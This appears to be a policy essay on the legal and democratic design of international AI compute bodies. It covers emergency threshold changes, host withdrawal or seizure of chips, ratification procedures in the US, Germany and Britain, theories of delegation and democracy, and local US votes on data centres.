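If delay would be a security risk, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets its Director-General immediately change the limits on training, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change expires after 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to extend it.

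Suppose the Director-General receives a report of a dangerous new training method and lowers the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. A hospital with 12 must then move its chips to a monitored site, even though the report may be wrong. The charter could protect the hospital in several ways.

| Safeguard | If nobody acts afterwards | Benefit to the hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
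| Expiry date | The order ends | A short disruption | A real danger may last longer |
| Later confirmation by the council | The charter decides whether the order ends or stays | Governments reconsider the order | One veto can settle the result |
| Judicial review | The order normally stays | Annulment, perhaps compensation | Slow, and secret evidence is hard to test |
| Published reasons | The order stays | It knows what to challenge | May reveal intelligence or the method itself |

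The draft combines the first two. Its article on emergency changes doesn't require the Director-General to publish reasons, although another article requires a public statement from a country that sabotages or bombs a data centre to stop superintelligence.

An expiry date makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Imagine that a false alarm costs members 1 unit for each day the order lasts, and that ignoring a true one costs 500. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is true and *d* the number of days, acting is better when

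500*p* > (1 − *p*)*d*, which means *p* > *d* ÷ (500 + *d*).

With a 30-day order, the Director-General should act if the chance is above about 6 per cent. If the order lasts two years while a court considers it, the chance should be above 59 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that 30 days are enough to deal with a real danger.)

What happens when the council fails to decide matters just as much if its members often disagree. Deadlock between the United States and China ends an emergency limit under the draft, whereas deadlock kept the supply rules in force under Euratom's treaty. A charter could keep a limit on very large training runs in force until the council rejects it, since a mistake there might be irreversible, and let orders against small users expire if the council does not act.

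Legal scholars discuss positions like the hospital's as a problem of global administrative law. Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued in 2005 that much of what international bodies do is administration, like the work of a national regulator. They wanted such bodies to meet similar standards: openness, a chance for affected people to be heard, reasons for decisions, and review.

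The UN's list of suspected al-Qaeda supporters is a useful comparison because it also combined urgency with secret evidence. A committee of the Security Council could have people's assets frozen around the world, and for years the people listed had no independent body to complain to. After court challenges, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. A single government can no longer keep someone on the list by blocking a decision in the committee, though the process still falls short of review by a court.

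The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni warned that good procedure can make unjust rules look acceptable. For example, a ministry in India might get a prompt hearing and a well-written decision about its 17th chip, under a limit that only the United States and China had agreed to.

### A host gives notice

Suppose a compute body owns 90,000 H100s, divided equally between three countries. One of them, country H, contributed a tenth of the capital and decides to leave.

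The charter can settle who owns the chips. If it gives the body legal personality and title to the equipment, the body keeps both if H leaves, although the land and the power connection probably belong to H or a local company. In the international project proposed by Forethought, the body would also own the models.

Notice periods for leaving an agreement range from 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention to a year under the Outer Space Treaty and two years between Estonia and Luxembourg. H's 30,000 chips fill about 417 racks and draw about 30 megawatts, not counting cooling. Since even the quickest countries take almost two years to build a data centre, a year's notice would be enough only if the other two hosts had spare power.

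Britain's departure from Euratom is the nearest real case. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, followed by an eleven-month transition. The withdrawal agreement ended the Community's formal ownership of nuclear material in Britain, and Britain agreed to pay for the inspection equipment it kept. H could similarly buy the chips. At the H100's release price they cost $1.02 billion, and after two years of a five-year life they would have a book value of $612 million. If the body's only assets were its 90,000 chips, H's tenth would be worth $184 million, so H would owe

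612 − 184 = $428 million.

The charter should also say whether H can choose to keep the chips, because their book value may be well below the price of replacements in a shortage.

Stored data and model weights are easy to copy to another site. The body can wipe every disk in H before it leaves, but it can't prove that nobody there made a copy.

If every member wanted to leave, the body would have to dissolve. The Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired in 2002 after fifty years, and its remaining money went into a fund for coal and steel research. A compute body could sell its chips, divide the proceeds, and give each member a copy of any harmless model. The members might prefer to delete a dangerous model, and they would do better to agree on this at the start, before any of them had a reason to want the model for itself.

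Some charters make leaving very difficult. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that withdraws must use its twelve months' notice to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face sabotage or attack if it then works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they made withdrawal difficult on purpose, because one departure could restart the race. But a government that has already decided to leave would lose so much by following the procedure that it might ignore it.

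Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under general treaty law, a member could then withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. The arrangement would be temporary, though, because its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

### A host seizes the site

Now suppose H sends soldiers into the data centre without notice. The body still owns the chips, and H has broken the charter and violated the body's immunity. On the reasoning of the International Court of Justice, the body can claim compensation for damage to its property. But no tribunal can hear the claim unless H has consented, and the International Court itself hears cases only between states. The charter therefore needs an arbitration clause that H accepts when it joins. Even with that clause, the chips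 are already two years old when H seizes them, so an award three years later would come at the end of their financial life.

The body could immediately withhold H's $184 million share and ask members for a larger deposit before they become hosts. The other members could refuse H spare parts and new chips. Russian airlines kept hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft in 2022 after sanctions ended the leases. The owners still had legal title and eventually recovered some of their money, but the airlines continued to fly the planes.

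Engineers can also give the body some physical control. Forethought would give every founding country's leaders a shutdown switch. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. This protects stored weights well, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so H might copy one that was running when the soldiers arrived, unless the chips also protected their memory.

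A shutdown switch that works by sending a signal has a similar weakness, because H can cut the cables first. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. These would stop by themselves once H was cut off, but Ansari classed a similar chip as speculative. They would also let another member stop H's hospitals during an ordinary dispute, and many governments want shared compute because of that danger.

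Spreading the chips over more countries reduces the damage from one seizure but makes a seizure more likely. If each host has a 2 per cent chance of seizing its site in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three does so is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 per cent,

and the body loses a third of its chips. With nine hosts the chance rises to about 17 per cent, but each seizure takes only a ninth. The average loss is the same, and a body that must keep hospitals running should prefer nine small risks to three large ones. A body that trains frontier models can't divide its chips so finely, and every extra site that holds the weights gives another government a chance to copy them. It could keep its most capable models out of some countries, but those countries would then have less reason to host its chips.

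## Effects on national constitutions, parliaments and courts

A compute body's charter can oblige member countries to pay for machines or admit inspectors, but a company that runs a data centre is subject to the law of the country where it operates. Each member's constitution determines who can accept the charter on the country's behalf. National courts then decide what legal effect the body's decisions have on organisations that did not sign the charter, such as hospitals and cloud companies.

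### How much authority a state grants

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) defines international delegation as two or more states giving an international body authority, in advance, to decide or act. Leaders at a G7 summit may reach important agreements, but a summit barely counts because they have given the group almost no authority beforehand. A body that only gives advice counts if states have asked it to advise.

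Delegation in this sense is common. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found it in almost half of international agreements, most often for settling disputes.

Bradley and Kelley measure how much a state delegates to an international body by the delegation's legal effect and the body's independence. Legal effect is greatest when national courts enforce the body's decisions directly, as they do with rulings of the European Court of Justice. A body is more independent if it has a vague mandate, its own income, and members who can't easily leave. The table applies their scheme to compute.

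| Body | Authority that members grant | Legal effect | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum or expert panel | Research and advice, if any | None that binds | Low for a forum, higher for a panel of experts |
| Jointly owned facility | Buying, running and sharing out machines | Mostly contracts and budgets | Low if members pay yearly, higher if customers pay |
| Inspecting agency | Monitoring, perhaps with findings of non-compliance | Members must admit inspectors | Depends on who can block an inspection |
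| Agency that can change compute thresholds | Making rules that fill in the treaty | Binds members, including any that voted against | High for members without a veto |

An international body can be independent of some members but not others. Under the draft agreement against superintelligence, for example, India would delegate far more authority than the United States or China, because those two would each have a veto.

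### Three routes through Washington

Suppose a treaty creates an agency that owns a reserve of chips, inspects large data centres, and can lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters by a two-thirds vote. Under the US Constitution, the executive has the main responsibility for making such agreements, but Congress also has an essential role (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

The president could submit the text to the Senate as a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The House of Representatives has no vote. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway, 2007) describes this procedure as unusual, since most states approve treaties much as they pass laws.

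A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary majority in both houses of Congress. Most lawyers think the president can always use one instead of a treaty, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* notes, although some senators have disagreed. Ending a Senate debate usually takes 60 votes, so a minority of senators could still block the agreement unless Congress had set special rules for it.

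A president can also conclude a sole executive agreement without asking Congress, though how far this power extends is controversial. It would be enough for a forum, and in 1981 the United States used it to create a tribunal with binding powers, as part of the deal with Iran that freed the American hostages in Tehran. The president suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran to make way for the tribunal. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* the Supreme Court upheld the suspension, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. A president could hardly rely on that history of claims settlements to justify sending foreign inspectors into Amazon's data centres.

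Hathaway worries that a government will use an international body to get policies that its legislature would refuse. She cites research finding that leaders were more likely to seek International Monetary Fund loans, which come with conditions, when more domestic actors could block their plans. A president who wanted strict compute limits might similarly prefer to have an international agency impose them. Hathaway proposes making more agreements through both houses of Congress, so that the legislators who make ordinary law also approve delegations of power to international bodies.

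### Approval in Germany and Britain

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal law for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. Article 24 also allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by law. A compute treaty would therefore go to the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. The Bundestag can reject a treaty but can't amend its text.

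British ministers ratify treaties themselves, but under a 2010 act they must normally lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days first. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify and then wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote, but nobody has to schedule one. To make a British company admit inspectors, ministers need a new law unless an existing one covers the case.

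| | United States | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on joining | Two-thirds of the Senate, or a majority in both houses; none for a sole executive agreement | A federal law | None required, but the Commons can hold up ratification |
| Money for the body | Both houses must approve it | The Bundestag approves it in the budget | The Commons approves it each year |
| Changed thresholds | Congress can accept them in advance or insist on a new law | The approving law can let the government adopt minor changes | Parliament can let ministers adopt them |
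| Exit | The president usually acts alone | The government usually acts alone | Parliament must pass an act if leaving would remove rights in domestic law |

Control of funding gives a legislature influence long after it has approved a treaty. In the 1990s, the United States refused to pay its UN dues until the organisation reformed. Congress could similarly withhold funding from an international compute body, which would quickly affect the body's operations if its chips needed replacing every five years.

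Legislatures have less say over leaving treaties than over joining them. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote, although Congress passed a law in 2023 that forbids them to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Britain's Supreme Court, however, held by eight votes to three in 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they gave notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would take away rights that Parliament had made part of domestic law.

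Congress can also override a treaty without the United States withdrawing from it. When a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply the later one, so a new law can cancel the treaty's effect at home. The country is still bound internationally, so it is then in breach.

### When a body changes its rules after ratification

Compute thresholds need frequent revision, so it matters a great deal whether the agency's later decisions become law in its member countries. The closest American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a dispute over a pesticide.

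The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, bans methyl bromide but lets its members agree on exemptions for critical uses. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced. They also decided that each country should take its existing stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency permitted the full amount of new production, although the country's stocks seemed to be at least as large as the entire exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to enforce the members' decisions.

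The judges let the group sue because the statistics implied that two to four of its nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer because of the EPA's rule. But they held that the treaty members' decisions were not "law" and that federal courts could not enforce them, since the treaty contained only an agreement to agree later. The courteompared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and reasoned that nobody would consider that limit American law.

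The court also feared that treating the decisions as law might be unconstitutional, because either Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or the members would have amended a treaty without the president and the Senate. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classes these remarks as dicta, comments that don't bind later courts. One of the three judges wrote separately to stress that the ruling did not cover judgments by an international tribunal.

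The Supreme Court took up such a judgment two years later in *Medellín v. Texas*. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* (McGinnis, 2009) approves of requiring a clear statement before an international body can bind people at home, because voters have even less control over such a body than over a domestic agency. The law professor Julian Ku wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) that American courts can deal with most international delegations by treating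 them as non-self-executing, meaning they have no force in court until Congress passes a law.

If the hospital with 12 H100s in the earlier emergency-limit example were in Ohio and the agency lowered the limit to 8, the hospital's duty would depend on how Congress had written the law implementing the treaty. Congress has used two methods for the ozone treaty alone. It defined the treaty to include later "adjustments" by the members, and a similar definition in the AI law would change the hospital's limit automatically. For methyl bromide, however, it told the EPA to follow the schedule in force on 21 October 1998. With a fixed date like that, the hospital could keep its 12 chips until Congress acted.

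If Congress adopts an international agency's compute limits as they stand on a fixed date, a hospital subject to them is protected from later changes, but the limits soon become outdated as training gets more efficient. As a compromise, Congress could direct an American regulator to consider each new limit and adopt it by regulation, which the hospital could challenge in an American court. However, other governments would know that the regulator might refuse to adopt a limit, so an American promise to follow the agency's limits would reassure them less.

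### Conditions set by Germany's Constitutional Court

German courts are more willing to give effect to an international body's decisions, but they have attached conditions. The Federal Constitutional Court set the first in 1974, in a ruling known as *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". A trading company had lost part of the deposit that European Community rules required for a licence to export maize meal, because it exported too little. The court said it would check Community law against German basic rights as long as the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights of its own. It found that the deposit rule did not violate those basic rights.

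The *Solange II* ruling followed in 1986, after German authorities refused a company a licence to import preserved mushrooms from Taiwan. By then the European Court of Justice had developed its own protection of rights, and the German court said it would stop checking individual Community measures as long as that protection remained broadly equivalent to Germany's.

Both rulings applied Article 24 of the Basic Law, the clause Germany would probably use to join a compute body. An agency that could shut down a company's cluster without a hearing would be easy to challenge in court. But the Community had much wider powers than a compute agency would have, and the court might require less of a body that only counted chips.

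In the 2009 *Lisbon* case, members of the Bundestag argued that the EU's Lisbon Treaty gave away too much of the Bundestag's power. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the treaty constitutional but struck down an accompanying German law because it gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too little say over later changes. Germany could not complete ratification until they had replaced that law. The court also held that the EU has only the powers its members confer, and that national parliaments must keep enough room for decisions on subjects such as criminal law, the use of force, and taxing and spending. It required parliament to approve by law before the government could agree to use a treaty clause that let the EU act where it lacked a specific power.

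The same objection would apply to a clause allowing a compute agency to do whatever is needed to "prevent dangerous training", but probably not to one allowing it to adjust a number within stated limits. In 2001 the court had allowed the government to accept NATO's new strategy without another parliamentary vote, because the strategy developed the existing treaty without changing it. But the court warned that the government could not go beyond what parliament had approved.

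Germany's Federal Constitutional Court acted on such a warning in 2020, when it ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by not properly justifying a bond-buying programme, and that the European Court of Justice had been wrong to uphold the programme. The bank supplied further reasons, the Bundestag accepted them, and the purchases continued. A member state of an international compute agency could obtain a similar explanation from the agency, but if courts in several member states each claimed the final say on the agency's powers, it could end up with different powers in each country.

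### Suing a body that has immunity

An international body's immunity may conflict with people's right to go to court. The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers employed by outside companies, had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. When one of those companies ended their contracts in 1990, they argued that German law on temporary staff had made them employees of the agency. The agency claimed immunity, and the German labour courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the men were right.

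The European judges unanimously found no violation of the men's rights. They accepted that immunity protects an organisation from interference by individual governments. They also considered it important whether the programmers had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, and thought they did, since the men could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. But the court added that states don't escape their human rights duties by giving tasks and immunities to an organisation.

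A claims tribunal would help a compute body with sites in Europe to protect its immunity from lawsuits. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a decision to deny immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, in a case about a dismissed employee, because the organisation's internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the UN's immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way of suing the UN. The court treated peacekeeping under the Security Council as a special case, and a government might argue that an agency set up to stop a dangerous AI is one too. The court also has no authority over the United States or China, where most AI computing hardware is located.

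### Inspectors at a private data centre

The United States admits international inspectors to private companies under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved that treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But the government could not require chemical companies to file declarations and open their sites until October 1998, when both houses passed a law allowing it, as vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* records. A president who took a compute treaty through the Senate alone would probably still need the House to approve similar powers over companies.

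The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a safety inspector could not search Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho, without a warrant. It also held that a judge could issue a warrant without suspicion of wrongdoing if inspectors had chosen the site under a neutral general plan. The chemical weapons law builds on this distinction.

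PolicyRisk's *§6725 Warrants* (2026) explains that officials must first ask the owner for permission, which the owner can refuse for any reason. For a routine inspection, the government then applies for an administrative warrant. It gives the judge the international secretariat's reasons for choosing the site and an affidavit that the convention is in force and the other legal conditions are met. Under the text on govinfo, the judge must then issue the warrant promptly. Wilfully obstructing an inspection is unlawful.

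A challenge inspection, which one member requests because it suspects another of cheating, needs a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses. *Section 6725 Warrants* requires probable cause, a sworn statement, and a precise description of the place and of what inspectors may seize.

Routine inspections would carry over to compute fairly easily. An agency could pick declared data centres at random, so a judge would have little to decide. Challenge inspections would be harder, because they concern the undeclared clusters that worry other governments most. If Chinese intelligence suspected a secret training run in Nevada, a judge would want evidence that Beijing might not be willing to share. Delay would also be a problem, because a large site could finish a banned training run within hours and then delete its records. A compute law could address this by requiring operators to keep tamper-evident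 logs, which inspectors could later obtain with a warrant.

Congress also gave the president power to refuse a chemical inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause into a compute law, the president could keep inspectors out of the military and frontier sites that mattered most, and the other members would be unlikely to keep their own sites open.

### Whether delegation reduces sovereignty

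Critics of delegation argue that a state gives up some sovereignty when it promises to obey an agency's decisions, because a sovereign state takes orders from nobody outside it. Hathaway replies that the state consents to the agency's control, since its own lawmakers choose to join and it can normally leave. The agency controls the state only as long as the state agrees, so delegation is often better understood as a way of using sovereignty than as a loss of it.

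She names four difficulties with her own answer, all of which arise with compute. The people who consent may not be the country's usual lawmakers, as when the Senate acts without the House. A later government may reject what an earlier one accepted. The body may also grow beyond what its founders expected. Her example is the European Court of Justice, which established that Community law overrides national law although the founding treaty did not say so. A government that agreed to have its chips counted has not plainly agreed to have them switched off, even if states create independent bodies because they want independent decisions.

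The last difficulty is unequal power. Hathaway draws on philosophers who say that a proposal is a coercive threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than some baseline. She contrasts the American warships that forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s with Mexico's entry into the North American trade agreement. She does not count Mexico's entry as coercion. Mexico may have joined only because staying out had become costly, but it had no right to stop its neighbours from trading with each other.

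A compute treaty that denied chips to outsiders would fall between the two cases. If the baseline is what a country could normally expect, a country that has bought chips freely for years is threatened when the sellers demand that it sign. If the baseline is what the country has a right to, the demand is not a threat, because nobody owes it chips. Hathaway's approach uses the second baseline, so nearly every signature would count as free consent. That test seems too lenient when a country's hospitals already depend on the supply.

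The loss also varies between members. Bradley and Kelley observe that the Dominican Republic and Iran accept similar limits when they delegate to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only Iran gives up something it might want to do. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would likewise constrain the United States heavily and Togo hardly at all. Togo might even gain control if its ministries moved from the servers of a foreign company, which can cut them off at will, to a jointly owned reserve in which Togo has a vote and a right to be heard.

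Hathaway's reply depends heavily on the possibility of leaving, and a legal right to leave can be hard to use. Bradley and Kelley give the euro as an example of a commitment so bound up with others that a member could hardly abandon it. A compute body that ran a country's tax office and hospitals would soon be in the same position. Suppose that the body's unwelcome decisions cost a country 3 units a year and that rebuilding its services elsewhere would cost 20. Leaving pays only if the country expects to put up with such decisions for more than

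20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 years.

If the country keeps a rehearsed backup that reduces the cost of leaving to 5, the period falls to 1.7 years. (The numbers are invented.) The country has the same legal right to withdraw in both cases, but with the backup its parliament could use that right before the next election. A legislature could therefore insist on funding the backup in the same vote that approves such a treaty.

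## Who gains and loses power at home

Even if a parliament can withdraw its country from a compute body, most voters will never follow what the body does. Whether membership makes a country less democratic depends largely on who would otherwise make those decisions. For compute, that may be a company, a foreign government or a county council.

### The argument that international bodies weaken democracy

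The American political scientist Robert Dahl concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably can't be one. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, quotes the core of his reasoning. Applied to delegation, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy should control the decisions that govern them.
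2. They have little control over foreign policy, even at home.
3. They would have less control over an international body, which is further away, answers to many countries at once and leaves most of its work to officials and experts.
4. So a country that hands decisions to such a body becomes less democratic.

The conclusion follows only if citizens had more control over the decisions before their country handed them over. The American order that took Claude Fable 5 offline also cut off users in Portugal, whose voters had not elected anyone involved. If an international body had made that decision, a Portuguese seat on it would have given Portuguese voters a little influence. American voters would have lost some influence, because they elect the president whose department gave the order.

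Dahl's argument is stronger for decisions that voters now make close to home, such as whether to allow a data centre in their county.

Moravcsik objects that critics compare international bodies with an ideal democracy that exists nowhere. Citizens have little time for politics, and they leave drug approvals and criminal trials to experts and courts. He thinks an international body deserves the benefit of the doubt if it performs about as well as the national systems it partly replaces. A body can meet this standard easily when the alternative is a decision by a foreign company's board, but much less easily when the alternative is a public vote.

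### The argument that they can strengthen it

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) argue in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* that international bodies can make established democracies work better. In their view, democracy requires limits on special interests, protection for minorities and well-informed debate, as well as participation. They accept that a distant body may reduce participation, but think improvements in the other three can outweigh the loss.

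Their main evidence on special interests comes from trade. A steel tariff brings a few firms large profits and costs each shopper very little, so only the firms lobby. Under a trade agreement, a country's exporters get access to foreign markets only if the country opens its own, so the exporters have a reason to lobby against the steel firms.

The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. They gain a great deal from weak rules, while everyone shares the risk of a dangerous model. An agreement would also make it harder for them to escape strict rules by training abroad.

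But a minister could also use the trade argument against a data centre's neighbours, who put up with the noise and new power lines while people all over the world use the models. The minister might call them a special interest and take away their right to refuse. Keohane and colleagues' definition gives the neighbours some protection because, following James Madison, it treats a group as a harmful faction only if its aims conflict with other people's rights or with the community's lasting interests. Unlike a steel firm, which has no right to make its customers pay more, residents may have a fair complaint if a data centre raises their bills.

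On minorities, Keohane and colleagues cite the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments by 2009 and ruled for the complainant in 80 per cent of cases. They also mention World Bank inspection panels, which drew attention to groups that governments had overlooked when planning development projects. A compute body that builds data centres could set up a similar panel for residents. The people who need one may be poor. A Cornell University study, described in CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, found that rising energy costs linked to AI data centres in 2025 fell hardest on lower-income rural households.

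Their example of better debate is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave politicians a shared account of the science. The UN's scientific panel on AI could do the same for a parliament that now hears mostly from companies and its own ministers.

Keohane and colleagues don't claim that international bodies always help. They criticise the UN's early terrorist asset freezes for punishing people without a hearing. They expect the best results where well-functioning democracies dominate the membership, which would not be the case in an inspection agency run jointly by the United States and China. They also set aside whether powerful countries dominate weak ones, which is probably the most important question about compute for a country like Togo.

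### Capture by the powerful

In *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Gartzke and Naoi (2011) reply that the problem with international bodies is that they are highly political, however distant they are from voters. They regard representation as the defining feature of democracy, and good debate and minority protection as benefits that a country can get in other ways. They also doubt that special interests influence only domestic politics. In one study they cite, contributions from financial companies heavily influenced how members of the US Congress voted on funding for the International Monetary Fund. Other studies found that governments had used foreign aid to buy votes at the United Nations and the International Whaling Commission.

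They also argue that an international body can improve a country's policy only if it seeks something the government would not have chosen alone. But the more its aims differ from the government's, the more reason domestic groups have to block the body or take it over.

In their answer, *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011), Keohane and colleagues say their critics have confused representation with participation. They argue that fewer direct votes can make policy more representative if mainly zealots or lobbyists turn out. But they accept that international bodies often create winners and losers, which attracts pressure from special interests, and they call this the most important point in the reply. They suggest researchers ask when such bodies are easier to capture than national governments acting alone.

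No international body yet inspects or limits AI compute, so any claim about who would gain or lose power at home is an inference from trade, aid and lending. A body that shares out chips looks easy to capture because it would hand out something scarce and worth billions. An inspection agency hands out less, but its rules can still favour some companies. For example, the draft agreement against superintelligence would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models but also protect their existing models from new competitors.

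### Ministers, parliaments and regulators

Government leaders gain power from international agreements because they negotiate the text and then present the legislature with a finished deal that it can usually only accept or reject. Keohane and colleagues describe this effect in American trade policy and in the European Union. They approve of it because a president represents a broader public than a member of Congress from a steel town does.

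Leaders would have a further advantage with compute because they control the information. A government learns about foreign clusters largely from its intelligence agencies, and about domestic ones partly from companies' confidential reports. A legislator would find it hard to check a minister's claim that the other side is complying. Congress could not read the agreement on military AI from the Shenzhen talks because no written statement included it.

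The trade argument would require leaders to resist AI companies better than legislators do, which is doubtful. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports that the heads of more than three dozen American technology companies accompanied President Trump to the Gulf in May 2025, and that the trip produced over $600 billion in deals.

Legislatures lose some freedom because the commitments are long. A parliament that agrees to help pay for an EU gigafactory, for example, could commit its country for six and a half years, including the time allowed for building. That is longer than the term of any national parliament in the EU.

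Keohane and colleagues predict that voters will resist giving up control of infrastructure spending, taxes and welfare, but will accept international bodies that set technical rules and settle disputes, because they already leave those tasks to specialists at home. If so, a body that sets compute thresholds should be easier to create than one that buys data centres. The gigafactory programme fits the prediction, since nine EU governments have not joined the purchase and others asked for more time to arrange the money. But their hesitation could also reflect doubts about demand.

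National regulators could gain or lose power. Most international organisations serve mainly as meeting places for national officials, who exchange methods and copy what works. Bank supervisors do this through the Basel Committee. An AI regulator with a staff of ten could learn from larger ones how to check a developer's compute records, which it might struggle to work out alone. Reporting duties can also strengthen particular officials at home. Keohane and colleagues cite research suggesting that, even in China, treaties gave more influence to departments open to foreign views.

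A national regulator would lose work if international inspectors took over its visits. It might also know things they don't, such as which warehouse owner has just applied for a second power line. National officials could keep using that knowledge if they did the inspections and the international body checked a sample. These are inferences from banking and other fields, where regulators don't face companies that own most of the world's equipment.

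### Companies as sellers and as suspects

A company can be a member of an international compute body, a supplier to it or a target of its inspections, and may be all three at once. Amazon, for example, could advise the body on its standards, rent it accelerators and have to admit its inspectors.

Companies already profit from governments' wish for control. Yew and colleagues call what these companies sell "sovereignty as a service", and warn that residents may end up paying for a company's own operations as well as for national AI. They mention that Meta has tried to make residents pay for a data centre's electricity supply. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025) asks "sovereignty for whom?" and suggests that many national AI projects may move public money to technology elites. Both pieces are short essays with more argument than data. The question applies equally to shared compute, because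 a treaty could give a country's ministry a secure supply while leaving people who live beside the data centre to pay the bills.

A joint buyer has more bargaining power than one ministry and could insist on better terms, including on who pays for the grid. But its supplier also gets a large customer that it can't lose because of a single election.

### How American towns voted

A data centre needs suitably zoned land, a grid connection and usually a lot of water, and local officials often control at least one of these. On 2 December 2026 the supervisors of Stafford County, Virginia, rejected a project called Potomac Creek in three separate votes. They refused to change the county's development plan, to rezone the farmland for heavy industry, and to permit a substation, according to a local campaigner's account in Eastland (2026), *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac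 Creek Applications*. Any one of these refusals could have held up the project.

Local consent matters more in the United States than anywhere else, because about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is there. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* puts the total at 45 measures. The table shows some of the results, with figures from Engadget, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026) and, for an earlier vote in April, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Passes Referendum On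 Data Center Deals* (2026).

| Place | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban data centres over 25 megawatts | 80% for |
| Perry, Ohio | Restrict data centres | 87% for |
| Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centres over 7.5 megawatts | 76% for |
| Hubbard, Ohio | Ban all data centres | 77% for |
| Joliet, Illinois | Restrict data centres | Nearly 80% for |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centres on a large area of city land | Nearly 71% against |
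| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Require a public vote on development incentives of $10 million or more | About 66% for |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require public hearings on large industrial projects | Rejected |

The caps would affect some kinds of compute much more than others. A rack of 72 accelerators uses at least 100 kilowatts, so a 25-megawatt site has room for at most

25,000 ÷ 100 × 72 = 18,000 accelerators,

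and fewer once cooling is included. That is less than a fifth of what a developer needs to train a frontier model, but plenty to run models for a health service. The shared reserve of 6,000 chips imagined earlier would draw about 8 megawatts, which Trenton would allow and Urbana would not.

By July 2026 more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered a pause on new data centres, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). That month New York's governor stopped the state's environmental department from issuing new discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the state writes standards for them, which her office expects to take up to a year. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze in April. FOX 4's *Denton passes 90-day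 moratorium on new data center developments* reports that a statewide pause in Texas expired in November and that the governor-elect plans another in January.

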